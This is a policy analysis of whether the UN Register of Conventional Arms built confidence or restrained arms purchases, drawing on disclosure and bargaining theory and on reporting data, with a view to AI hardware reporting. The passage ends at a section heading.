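# Whether the UN Register of Conventional Arms Built Confidence or Restrained Arms Purchases, and What That Suggests for AI Hardware Reporting

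## What the register asks states to report and what it was meant to achieve

The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms is a public record of the international trade in heavy weapons. Every year since 1993, the UN has asked its member governments to list the tanks, warships, combat aircraft and other major arms they exported or imported in the previous calendar year. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) collects the answers and publishes them in an online database. The register covers only conventional arms, which excludes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

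The register came out of the 1990–91 Gulf War. Iraq had bought much of its arsenal legally, from Western states and the Soviet Union, before it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. *The Future of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (Wezeman 2003) recounts that the shock sent world leaders looking for a quick way to prevent another such surprise. A group of government experts had been studying openness in the arms trade since January 1990 and already had a proposal. They argued in the UN Secretary-General's *Study on ways and means of promoting transparency in international transfers* (1991) that a lack of information about arms purchases leads governments to misjudge one another, that such misjudgements fuel some excessive build-ups, and that the UN should set up a register. The UN General Assembly did so in December 1991 with resolution 46/36 L, *Transparency in Armaments* (1991),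 by 150 votes to none. Cuba and Iraq abstained, and China was among the 14 states that did not vote.

### The seven categories

The UN asks states to report on seven categories of weapon. According to Wezeman, governments thought these the most useful for aggression. They are also the hardest to hide, so official figures on them give away few secrets. The drafters used the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limits the first five of the seven, as a technical model. A group of governmental experts (the expert group) reviews the register about every three years, and the definitions have widened somewhat since 1991. *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, 2024) lists the definitions as they stood at the start of 2024.

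| Category | Definition in 1991, in short | Main changes by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| I. Battle tanks | At least 16.5 tonnes, with a main gun of at least 75 mm | None |
| II. Armoured combat vehicles | Carry four or more infantrymen, or have a weapon of at least 20 mm or an anti-tank missile launcher | Weapon threshold down to 12.5 mm; any missile launcher counts |
| III. Large-calibre artillery | At least 100 mm | Threshold down to 75 mm |
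| IV. Combat aircraft | Armed fixed-wing or variable-wing aircraft | Armed drones count too |
| V. Attack helicopters | Helicopters with guided weapons and an aiming system | Armed uncrewed helicopters count too |
| VI. Warships | At least 850 tonnes | At least 500 tonnes, or smaller with missiles or torpedoes of 25 km range |
| VII. Missiles and launchers | Guided missiles with a range of at least 25 km, and their launchers | Unguided rockets of that range and portable anti-aircraft launchers count too; other ground-to-air missiles do not |

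Since 2006 the UN has also asked states for figures on small arms and light weapons, which go in a separate part of the form. In December 2025 the General Assembly agreed to adapt the register's scope again, on the advice of the latest expert group.

The register covers only complete weapons. A government that imports tank engines or gun barrels need not report them, and strictly speaking it need not report a whole weapon that arrives as a kit. The 1991 experts acknowledged that full transparency would also include components, technical knowledge and services, but they wrote that a narrow definition would be easier to introduce and that the UN could broaden it later.

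### What a return contains

A return is one state's annual report to the register. The form has a line for each category, and on it the government enters the other country in the deal and the number of items. Wezeman and colleagues give an example. State X imports 10 tanks of one type and 15 of another from state Y. Its entry might look like this:

| Category | Exporter | Number of items | State of origin, if different | Intermediate location | Remarks (optional) |
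|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Battle tanks | Y | 25 | – | – | 10 of type A, 15 of type B |

State X could leave the last column empty and still report everything the UN asks for. A neighbour would then learn only that X received 25 tanks from Y, and not whether they are new or forty years old, which matters a great deal to that neighbour. The missile category is even cruder. The UN Department for Disarmament Affairs' *United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (2001), an instruction booklet for officials, gives the example of a state that exports six launchers and 500 missiles. An entry of "506", with no further explanation, meets the requirement.

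The form has no dedicated space for price, performance or where the buyer will station the weapons. This was partly deliberate. The 1991 experts held that openness should never make a state more vulnerable to attack, and they named performance and precise location as details that states might reasonably withhold.

A state that had no exports or imports in the seven categories can report this by sending a nil return. Without one, a reader cannot tell a country that bought nothing from a country that bought arms and did not report them. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), the yearly letter asking governments to report, also gives states the option of a "rolling" nil return, which stays valid for three years provided the state does not intend to trade in major arms during that time.

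The register defines a transfer as an export or import in which legal title to weapons and control over them pass from one state to another. The weapons usually cross a border as well, but they need not. The 2001 booklet gives the hypothetical example of a battalion that state A has stationed in state B. If A ships in 20 more tanks for its own battalion, no transfer has taken place, even though the tanks have crossed a border. If A later sells the battalion's tanks to B, both governments should report a transfer, even though the tanks have not moved.

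Governments report only completed deliveries, not orders, and each applies its own rules for deciding when a transfer takes effect. Reports for each calendar year are due by 31 May of the next, so a government need not report a warship handed over in early January until nearly 17 months later. The contract for the ship may have been signed years before the handover.

### Who checks the returns

Reporting is voluntary, and no inspectors check the returns. Wezeman reports that the drafters considered making reporting a political commitment or even a legal obligation, but chose voluntary returns as the fastest way to start. UN staff enter the figures as governments submit them, and a state that finds a mistake can send a correction at any time.

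The register's only built-in check is that both sides of a deal are asked to report it. If X lists 25 tanks from Y, then Y's return should list 25 tanks to X, and since returns are public, anyone can compare them. Matching returns from two governments with separate records are decent evidence that the delivery happened as stated. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because one side may have concealed something, or the two may have dated the delivery differently or put the same vehicle in different categories. If only one side reports, there is nothing to compare its figures with, and if neither does, the deal doesn't appear in the register. The 1991 experts suggested that a consultative commission, or even verification, might in the longer term sort out conflicting figures, but the General Assembly provided for neither.

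The largest gap in the design concerns weapons that never change hands between states. The General Assembly "calls upon" governments to report exports and imports, but only "invites" them to add background information on their military holdings (the weapons they already have) and on what they buy from their own industry. This was meant to be temporary, "pending the expansion of the Register", and the Assembly asked for a report on how to include holdings and domestic production early. More than three decades later, both are still optional, for states "in a position to do so". As a result, a country that imports its tanks discloses each year's deliveries in a full return, while a rival that builds its own can send an equally full return and disclose almost nothing. Wezeman gives the example of India, whose reported imports were small in the register's first decade because it produced most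 of its weapons in these categories itself.

### Confidence-building and arms limitation

The register does not stop a state from buying weapons. It is a confidence-building measure, meaning a step, such as exchanging information, that aims to reduce fear and misjudgement between states without limiting their weapons. A state can comply fully with such a measure while doubling its army. Arms limitation agreements restrict the weapons themselves. For example, the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set ceilings on tanks, artillery and aircraft and required the parties to destroy or convert any they held above those ceilings.

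The UN counts some limits on weapons as confidence-building measures. UNODA's *Military confidence building measures* lists a group of "constraint measures", which includes restrictions on the number of weapons in use. But it puts the exchange of information on arms transfers in a different group, under communication. The 1991 experts, who were proposing a transparency measure, wrote that such measures are not in themselves measures of limitation. They hoped that openness would make limits easier to agree on, and pointed to Europe, where a 1986 agreement on openness about military activities had helped states reach the treaty of 1990.

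That hope explains why the General Assembly promised more in the resolution than a reporting form could deliver by itself. The Assembly expected openness to "enhance confidence, promote stability, help States to exercise restraint, ease tensions". It also spoke of reducing "dangerous misperceptions about the intentions of States" and declared itself determined to "prevent the excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms".

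This last aim is the most famous and the hardest to test. A destabilising accumulation is a build-up that makes war more likely, but the resolution doesn't set a number of tanks or a ratio between neighbours that would count as one, and it doesn't name a body to decide. Anyone judging whether the register worked therefore has to rely on claims that can be checked against some record, and the aims yield three.

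### Three claims that evidence could support or undermine

The register may have reduced misperception, meaning mistaken beliefs about another state's weapons or intentions. Good evidence would be a case in which officials revised an estimate of a rival's forces after reading its return to the register, or asked about an entry and were reassured by the answer. A general statement that transparency is valuable would be much weaker evidence, since governments say that about many things. A return can correct a belief only if it contains something the reader did not know, and readers already knew a good deal. Intelligence services watch their neighbours, and research institutes such as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) have published data on arms transfers since the late 1960s.

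Even if the register did prevent a war scare, the success might be invisible, because a scare that never started produces no documents. Relations between rivals also change for many reasons, so a calmer decade after 1993 could be due entirely to the end of the Cold War.

The claim that the register restrained purchases means that states bought or sold fewer or less threatening weapons than they otherwise would have. The main obstacle to proving this is the missing counterfactual, since nobody can observe what Pakistan or Greece would have bought without the register. The closest thing to direct evidence would be an order that a government cancelled or cut because it would have to appear in a return, or because a rival's return showed that it was unnecessary.

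Failing that, one can look for patterns, but each could mislead. World arms transfers had peaked in the mid-1980s and were already falling when the General Assembly voted, so lower purchases after 1993 are weak evidence that the register had an effect. Comparing states that report with states that do not introduces a selection effect, because the two groups differ to begin with. A government at peace with its neighbours, for example, may both report more readily and buy less. The UN also asked all its members to report at once, so there was no group of countries outside the scheme to serve as a control. A fall in imports might mean only that a state had started making its own weapons, which it need not report.

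The 1991 experts conceded that information about other states' transfers might instead lead some governments to acquire more arms than they would have without it. Evidence that a state reacted to a return is therefore evidence of restraint only if it shows that the state acquired fewer arms as a result.

**The register made openness normal.** This claim is about habits and expectations, and evidence for it is easier to observe than for the other two. Such evidence would include governments that report every year, even when they have something awkward to report, and that fill in the optional column without being pressed. It would also include laws or treaties that adopt the register's form, and governments that feel they have to explain why they did not report. Counts of reporting states need careful reading, because how normal openness appears depends on the count used. According to UNODA,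 175 states have reported at least once, and 75 sent returns in 2025.

This claim also lacks a counterfactual. Openness about military affairs was spreading before the register existed. The UN had been collecting reports on military spending since the early 1980s, with about 40 states taking part by 1991, and European governments had gone further. Some of the countries that began sending returns in 1993 would probably have published similar figures anyway. The claim is also the least demanding of the three, because openness could become normal without reducing fear or arms purchases. A government could spend thirty years reporting deliveries that its neighbours had already read about in the newspapers.

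## How published arms data could calm rivals, and when it would not

The General Assembly's hopes for the register rest on three assumptions: that governments buy some of their weapons because they fear their neighbours, that some of this fear is mistaken, and that published figures can correct it. Political scientists and economists have studied each assumption, though mostly not in relation to the register. Their work suggests that published figures can help, but under narrower conditions than the resolution implied.

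### Arming out of fear

Two governments can both want peace and still arm against each other. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that this happens because the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. But a navy that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so it threatened Germany whatever the British intended.

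Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it gets worse when leaders don't realise that they look threatening. A government that assumes its neighbours know it is peaceful will take any arming by them as proof of bad intentions. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing at which the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, agreed that only a country contemplating aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty.

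Information can help because each side's choices depend on what it expects the other to do. Jervis compares rivals to hunters who would all rather trap a stag together, but who will each chase a rabbit if they doubt that the others will stay at their posts. He argues that inspection can ease this dilemma where both sides would cooperate if they trusted the other to do so. A return to the UN Register could help in the same way, though more modestly. If a government feared that its neighbour had imported 300 tanks and then learns that the figure was 100, it can safely buy fewer itself.

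The same return would alarm a government that had guessed 50. Published figures reduce arms purchases on balance only if governments that lack them tend to guess too high, or buy extra weapons as insurance against the worst case. That is plausible, since military planners are supposed to prepare for the worst, but it won't hold for every pair of rivals. The effect also depends on which government reads the figures. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed. Throughout the interwar years the French saw Germany as more of a threat than the British did, so the same German figures could have reassured the British government and frightened the French one.

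Weapon counts also do not show what the weapons are for. Jervis warns that leaders who are very alert to the security dilemma may treat an aggressor as though it were merely insecure, as Britain did with Hitler. An accurate count of German aircraft would not by itself have corrected that mistake. Jervis notes that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a state will stay peaceful, although it can give warning if the state begins to arm. The register gives little warning because deliveries appear in it so late.

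### Why rivals cannot simply tell each other the truth

Fear explains why states arm, but not why they fight when fighting harms both. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, works through a simple case. Two states dispute something worth $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects to gain $30 from war (half of $100, minus $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each expects to gain $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much, so their disagreement about relative strength rules out a peaceful bargain.

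Fearon argues that ignorance alone cannot explain a war, because each state could tell the other what it knows about its own forces, and both would gain from a shared estimate. In his account, states don't share what they know because they are also bargaining. They have a reason to exaggerate their strength, since a state that seems strong gets better terms. They also have a reason to conceal weaknesses and war plans, since revealing them may make a state easier to attack.

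This makes mere announcements worthless. Suppose state A demanded less whenever state B claimed to be ready to fight. B would make the claim whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but German leaders discounted it. Three days earlier, they had told their ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

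A state's report to the register is, on its own, not much more credible than an announcement. It becomes more credible when the exporter reports the same deal, but weapons that a state builds for itself have no exporter to report them.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows how much a count of weapons can leave out. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Fearon attributes much of the gap to things that only the Japanese knew: they had far better intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their own army. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their troops, and revealing the plan of attack might have spoiled it. A list of imported warships would not have shown Japan's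 intelligence, the quality of its army or its plan.

In *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, a register that removed some uncertainty would shift the odds of war a little, and no single crisis could show this effect.

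### Openness that does harm

More information will not resolve some disputes, because they do not stem from misunderstandings. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord made this case in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), a study of seven crises from 1812 to the 1969 border clash between China and the Soviet Union. According to a summary in The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, neither side wanted war in any of the seven, but four led to war anyway. Finel and Lord conclude that an open society's abundance of information does not usually make peace more likely.

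That is reasonable evidence that openness is not enough to keep the peace. It is less relevant to the register, because a sample of crises leaves out any quarrel that openness calmed before it became a crisis. The study also concerns how much information is available in general, and a yearly table of tank deliveries is a very small part of that.

In a later book, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Limits of Transparency*, Lord writes that information about military capabilities "may show vulnerability and encourage aggression by the strong against the weak". It can also draw attention to real hostility. Returns to the Register could have both effects. If a country with no arms industry reports no imports for ten years, a stronger neighbour can work out that the country's tanks are getting old. If a government that its neighbours already distrust reports 200 new tanks, they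 have one more reason to distrust it. Lord still thinks transparency is good for international politics on balance, but doubts that it is an easy route to peace.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this worry formally. They ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons when arming is expensive and a deal could leave both sides better off. The usual explanation is fear of cheating. A state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect, but the rival may then also learn where to attack.

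In the model, states A and B bargain over a dispute in repeated rounds. B can try to arm at cost k, and in any round the attempt succeeds with probability λ. A can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. Under a deal, B refrains from arming in return for better terms from A. B can also open itself to monitoring, such as by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or voluntarily reporting information. A detects an attempt to arm with probability τ, which rises as B becomes more open.

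For a deal to hold, B must not want to cheat in secret:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the weight, below 1, that the states put on the next round compared with this one. S is how much more the two sides get from the deal than they would if it collapsed. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. The left side is what A can threaten to withdraw, multiplied by the chance that A discovers the cheating. A discovers it if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons are then visible, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The smallest τ that satisfies the condition is the least openness that will reassure A.

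But A must also not be tempted to exploit what it learns:

1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is the total value of the disputed issues over all future rounds, with each round worth 1, if nobody arms or fights. The left side adds up what the two states could get by leaving the deal. The 1 is the current round, which they have already settled. W(τ) is what A could expect from turning on B in the next round, using whatever the monitoring revealed. The remaining terms are what B could expect from shutting the monitors out and arming openly, with N for success and V for failure. If the left side is larger than the right, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal. W rises with τ, so the condition limits how much openness the deal can include.

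When A's own intelligence is too weak to reach the floor, a deal is possible only if the floor is at or below the ceiling. Suppose A needs a 60% chance of catching B in any round. If B is safe at any level up to 80%, the two can agree on a level between 60% and 80%. If B is safe only up to 50%, there is no deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race. If monitoring had no military side effects, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

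Their historical evidence includes the arms talks between the world wars. France insisted on inspections before it would limit land and air forces, and Britain refused them. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Ministers feared that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The powers did limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. In a more successful Cold War example, before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, US negotiators devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

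These records are good evidence that officials thought in these terms, since many said so in private papers. They are weaker evidence of how often the trade-off actually prevented a deal, because a government that doesn't want limits can also use security as an excuse.

The model needs some adjustment to fit the register, which sets no limits for states to cheat on. The floor becomes the amount of information that would persuade a rival to buy less or worry less. The drafters clearly had the ceiling in mind, since they let states withhold the weapons' performance and location and chose weapons that are hard to hide. Spies could count battleships in the 1920s for much the same reason. Returns are safe to publish partly because rivals can find out most of what is in them, but information a rival already has cannot reassure it any further. Coe and Vaynman also point out that a state will reveal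 any fact whose disclosure helps it, with or without an agreement. A register therefore adds something only when it gets governments to publish figures they would otherwise have withheld.

The trade-off is more severe for some states and weapons than for others. A closed government, whose factories and bases hold many other secrets, risks more by opening up than one whose press already covers military affairs. Military goods that resemble civilian ones need closer monitoring. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study this problem in *Dual Use Deception*, and it clearly applies to AI chips.

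### Why silence could look guilty

Economists have an explanation for why a government would volunteer information even if openness carries risks. They developed it for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a box that may hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet or be vague, but cannot lie. If the label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. A seller with even a few apples therefore has a reason to label the box correctly.

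Arms reporting would spread without a treaty requiring it, through a process economists call unravelling. The states with the least worrying purchases would report first, to distinguish themselves from the rest. The remaining states would then look worse on average, so the least worrying of them would report too. This would continue until only the states with the most worrying purchases were silent, and everyone would know why they were.

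Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer. The customer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is bad, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. In a variation, the customer can take in only a few facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the customer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. The register's optional remarks column gives governments a similar choice, since they can describe the deals they are happy to explain and give only numbers for the others.

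The result depends on strict assumptions, and the register does not meet several of them. One is that reporting takes no effort. In practice, an official has to collect figures from the armed forces and customs and get them approved, and a small ministry with harmless purchases may not bother. Another is that readers know whether a state has anything to report. Nil returns provide that information, so the fall in their number over the years matters more than it might seem. The reports must also be truthful, and for many deals nobody can confirm that they are.

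Readers of arms data want different things, unlike Grossman's buyers, who all want more apples. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue in *Silence is Safest* that silence may be safest for someone who is unsure what the audience wants to hear. A government may want to look strong to a rival and modest to the foreign donors who support its budget, but the same return goes to both. Bond and Zeng also mention research showing that restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not display them, while moderately good restaurants did, to stand out from worse ones. A state that everyone already considers harmless may likewise see little point in proving it.

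Readers may also draw the wrong conclusion when a state does not report. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player could disclose information to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Governments rarely get such feedback, because they may never learn what a non-reporting state bought.

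The opposite mistake can do much more harm. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Senior US officials reasoned like Grossman's buyers and took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although even a state without such weapons had a strong reason to resist inspection. The United States invaded in 2003.

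### A worked example

How suspicious readers should be of a state that doesn't report depends mostly on how often harmless states report. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 20 have made a worrying purchase. Six of them report it and 14 stay silent. All reports are truthful, so readers have to guess only about the silent states.

If 95% of the 80 harmless states report, only four of them are silent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a silent state has made a worrying purchase:

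(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.14 / 0.18 ≈ 78%

If only 35% of the harmless states report, the 0.05 becomes 0.65 and the answer drops to 0.14 / 0.66, or about 21%.

| | 95% of harmless states report | 35% of harmless states report |
|---|---|---|
| Silent states with a worrying purchase | 14 | 14 |
| Silent harmless states | 4 | 52 |
| Suspicion before reporting | 20% | 20% |
| Suspicion of a silent state | 78% | 21% |

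States with something to hide behave the same way in both columns. In the right-hand column, their silence hardly stands out because so many harmless states are silent too. If only 10% of harmless states reported, a silent state would have about a 16% chance of hiding something, slightly below the average for all states.

Either situation can sustain itself. If silence raises suspicion to 78%, a harmless state has a strong reason to file its return on time, which keeps the silent group small. But hardly any government will find the paperwork worthwhile if silence raises suspicion by only one percentage point, and a state with a worrying purchase can then stay silent and attract almost no extra suspicion. Silence could therefore stop being embarrassing simply because harmless states no longer bothered to file, without any state deciding to deceive anyone.

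Actual governments also use intelligence reports and newspapers, and they don't start with the same 20% suspicion of every country. A missing return from Iceland would mean something different from a missing return from a country with a disputed border, even if both had reported at the same rate in the past.

### What each theory predicts

These theories lead to different expectations about the register's record.

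| Theory | Who should report | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma (Jervis) | Rivals that fear each other but would both prefer peace | Both buy less if they had overestimated each other; a state bent on conquest does not |
| Private information (Fearon) | States whose figures help their bargaining position or leave it unchanged | Rivals revise their estimates only when another source backs up the return |
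| Transparency–security trade-off (Coe and Vaynman) | States with no dangerous rival, or whose weapons are already well known | Very little between tense rivals, who reveal only what is safe |
| Disclosure with checkable, cheap reports (Grossman, Milgrom) | Nearly everyone except the states with the most worrying purchases | Participation climbs and stays high, and silence draws questions |
| Disclosure when those conditions fail | States that find reporting easy or want credit for openness | Participation can fall without anyone paying a price for silence |

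Several of these predictions overlap, which limits what a count of returns can prove. Governments in a tense region might file few returns because they are hiding large purchases, because they are hiding weakness, as Britain was in 1932, or because they are short of staff. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by finding out what the states that did not report bought, using exporters' returns or independent records.

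The trend in reporting over time is better evidence of whether unravelling is at work. If it were, harmless states would fill early gaps to escape suspicion, and neighbours would soon ask why a government had stopped reporting. If governments can stop for years without being questioned, silence carries no penalty, and the states with the most to hide have no reason to report.

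## How much of the arms trade the returns cover

A deal enters the register if either the buyer or the seller reports it, so the number of states that report and the share of the trade they reveal don't have to rise or fall together.

### How many states report

The number of states reporting to the register grew through its first decade and then fell sharply. *Developing the UN Register* (Chalmers and Greene, 1997) counts 82 states in 1993 and 92 in 1996. *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022) puts the number at 124 in 2001, about two-thirds of the UN's membership. *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures* (Wezeman and Wezeman) puts the all-time low at 41 states, in 2021. UNODA counted 74 states in 2023, 65 in 2024 and 75 in 2025.

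Only a partial count exists for 2026. Nijs (2026), an official at the secretariat of the Arms Trade Treaty, found in *Status of Reporting* that 72 states had sent the register a return on their 2025 transfers by 23 August 2026. The treaty took effect in December 2014 and obliges its parties to report their arms transfers every year.

"Returns for 2021" can mean returns sent during 2021, whatever period they cover, or returns about transfers made in 2021, which governments send the following year or later. UNODA and Wezeman and Wezeman count the states that sent a return during the year, while others count returns by the year of the transfers. Wezeman and Wezeman's 41 states reported during 2021, mostly on 2020. Holtom and colleagues also give a figure of 41 for 2021, but they count the states that had reported on 2021 by September 2022. A SIPRI count at the end of 2019 found only 35 returns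 on transfers made in 2018, which is below the "all-time low". Combining the two kinds of count in one series will produce a false trend.

Counts of reporting states differ even when they use the same definition. For 2023, Wezeman and Wezeman count 70 states and UNODA counts 74. Wezeman and Wezeman combined the UN's annual report, its online database and information from UNODA staff, because neither published record is complete. They stopped counting on 31 December, and UNODA may have included returns that were not public by then.

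Late returns most affect counts by year of transfer, because those totals keep growing as late returns arrive. The earlier counts below come from Holtom and colleagues, Wezeman and Wezeman, the ATT Secretariat, and *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett 2025), a study for the Stimson Center, a US think tank. The later counts come from Nijs.

| Year of the transfers | Earlier count of returns | Count in August 2026 |
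|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 (mid-2022) | 65 |
| 2022 | 70 (end of 2023) | 79 |
| 2023 | 69 (2025) | 72 |
| 2024 | 68 (October 2025) | 76 |
| 2025 | – | 72 |

Late returns have since filled much of the apparent slump in reporting for 2021. The slump in the years just before that looks real, since Stohl and Bramlett find a sharp rise from returns covering 2020 to those covering 2021, even with late ones included. A return that arrives two or three years late still completes the archive, but it is of little use to a neighbouring state that had to set its defence budget before then.

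Part of the recovery comes from reports that governments wrote for the treaty. Since 2022, the treaty's standard form has had a box that governments can tick to let the UN use the same information as a register return. Governments ticked it for 41 of the 70 treaty reports on 2025, up from 31 of 80 for 2021, according to Nijs. Some of these reports add no new state to the register, since Holtom and colleagues found that 11 of the first 18 states to give permission publicly were apparently in its figures already. But the 2025 expert group, which Stohl and Bramlett quote, concluded that the practice had raised reporting from regions that sent few returns in the 2010s, particularly Africa and Latin America and the Caribbean.

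UNODA was also running training workshops and contacting governments during these years, so the box does not explain all of the increase. Still, if a government resumes reporting when it only has to tick a box, its earlier failure to report probably had more to do with paperwork than with secrecy. For the same reason, the higher count is weak evidence that governments have come to value the register more.

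### The disappearance of nil returns

Most of the returns that disappeared after 2001 were nil returns. Holtom and colleagues report that these averaged 59% of submissions in 2000–2003 but made up only 10% for 2020. Applying those shares to the totals of 124 and 41 gives about 73 nil returns in 2001 and four for 2020. Returns that listed transfers fell much less, from about 51 to 37, so nil returns account for roughly five-sixths of the decline. This estimate is crude, since it applies a four-year average to a single year and combines totals from two sources, but only a very large error would change the conclusion.

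Holtom and colleagues summarise several reasons the 2022 expert group suggested for why governments did not submit returns. Many had no dedicated staff to compile a return, and some saw little connection between heavy weapons and their own security problems, such as terrorism and organised crime. Governments also had other reports to write, and the UN office that chases up returns was short of capacity. Government experts drew up this list and had little reason to accuse other governments of concealment, and Holtom was a consultant to four of the expert groups. But the effect of the treaty's tick box also supports these explanations.

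Grossman and Milgrom's theory of disclosure predicts close to the opposite, since it was mostly states with nothing to report that fell silent.

Some states that did not report had imported weapons, though. Chalmers and Greene note that exporters' returns in 1997 listed major weapons delivered to Angola, Botswana, Cameroon, Eritrea, Rwanda and Sudan, none of which sent a return. At that point no state in sub-Saharan Africa had ever reported importing a major weapon.

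### How so few states can cover most of the trade

UNODA estimates that the register covers around 90% of the volume of the global arms trade. SIPRI (2019) cites an earlier version of the estimate, "over 90 per cent". Coverage can be this high with a participation rate below 40% because a few countries sell most of the world's major weapons. In 2012–2021 the five largest exporters accounted for 75% of transfers and the largest 20 for 98%, according to SIPRI data in Holtom and colleagues' article. Complete returns from those 20 would have covered 98% of the trade even if the UN's other 173 members had reported nothing.

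Most large exporters report. All of the top 20 exporters of 1992–2021 have sent at least one return, and half of them reported for at least 27 of the 30 years. Coverage could therefore stay high while more than 80 states dropped out, and the loss of 69 nil returns removed no weapons from the record.

The same concentration means that one missing return can greatly reduce coverage. The United States accounted for 42% of transfers in 2021–2025, according to SIPRI data reported by Cabral (2026). It sent no return in 2022 because of staffing problems and filed the overdue one in 2023. Russia, the second-largest exporter in 2018–2022, did not report on 2022, which was only the second year it had missed.

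Returns on 2024 were a more serious case. Stohl and Bramlett name all 68 states whose returns had arrived by 5 October 2025, more than four months after the deadline. The list does not include the United States, France or Russia, the three largest exporters of 2021–2025, even though the number of returns looked healthy. Going by the shares that Cabral reports, those three supplied close to 60% of all transfers in the period, so exporters' returns could have covered only about 40% of the trade, plus whatever the buyers of American, French and Russian weapons chose to declare. Shares for 2024 alone may differ somewhat from the five-year average. Eight more returns on 2024 had arrived by August 2026, and some may be from the missing exporters.

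The 90% figure is best read as an estimate for years in which the main exporters report, and UNODA gives no yearly breakdown. The figure also leaves out anything states are not asked to report, such as components and weapons they build for themselves. In 2023, only 12 of 70 returns included military holdings and four included purchases from national production, according to Wezeman and Wezeman.

Coverage measures how much of the arms trade a reader could have found in the returns. High coverage does not show that defence ministries looked, or that the register calmed anyone or discouraged a purchase. To say that the returns contain 90% of the trade, outsiders also need a figure for the whole trade from another source, so the better they can measure the register's coverage, the less new information they can get from it.

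### Whether buyers and sellers agree

A deal counts as covered if one government reports it, even if the report is inaccurate. To test accuracy, Chalmers and Greene compared exporters' entries with importers' in the returns that governments sent in 1997. Exporters listed 152 transfers. For 56 of them, the importer had sent no return, so there was nothing to compare. For the other 96, the importer gave the same information in 40 cases (42%). Importers therefore confirmed only about a quarter of all the reported exports.

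Only 18% of the exports the United States reported matched its customers' figures, the lowest rate of any significant exporter. Its rate had been the lowest in previous years too. Chalmers and Greene blame bureaucratic obstacles inside the US government, where some officials doubted the register's value.

Two cases from the same year show how large the errors could be. Hungary reported importing 100 T-72 tanks from Belarus, which had never reported an export to Hungary. Turkmenistan reported exporting 530 tanks and 134 combat aircraft to Russia, but Russia reported receiving none. Chalmers and Greene suggest that Turkmenistan may have entered its own arsenal in the wrong part of the form. Adding up the exporters' returns would have shown more tanks going to Russia than to all of the Middle East and North Africa, where exporters reported sending 484.

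Many mismatches have more ordinary causes, such as differing rules on which date to report. Suppose a buyer takes ownership of ten aircraft at the factory in December and flies them home in January. If the seller reports the December date and the buyer reports the January one, their returns will disagree in both years, even though each government followed its own rules.

Some governments also report exports they have authorised rather than delivered. The register is meant to record completed deliveries, but Stohl and Bramlett found that the United Kingdom's return on 2024, which it also used as its treaty report, mixed the two without marking which was which. If a government licenses the export of 40 armoured vehicles and the manufacturer ships 15 that year, the exporting government may report 40 and the importing government 15.

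A low match rate does not show which side is wrong, and it counts a sale of two guns the same as a sale of 100 tanks. Chalmers and Greene also warn against wanting too high a rate, since two governments can produce a perfect match by agreeing on the figures beforehand. The returns they compared are nearly 30 years old. They are good evidence that early returns were unreliable in detail, but not of how accurate returns are now.

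### American combat aircraft in 2022

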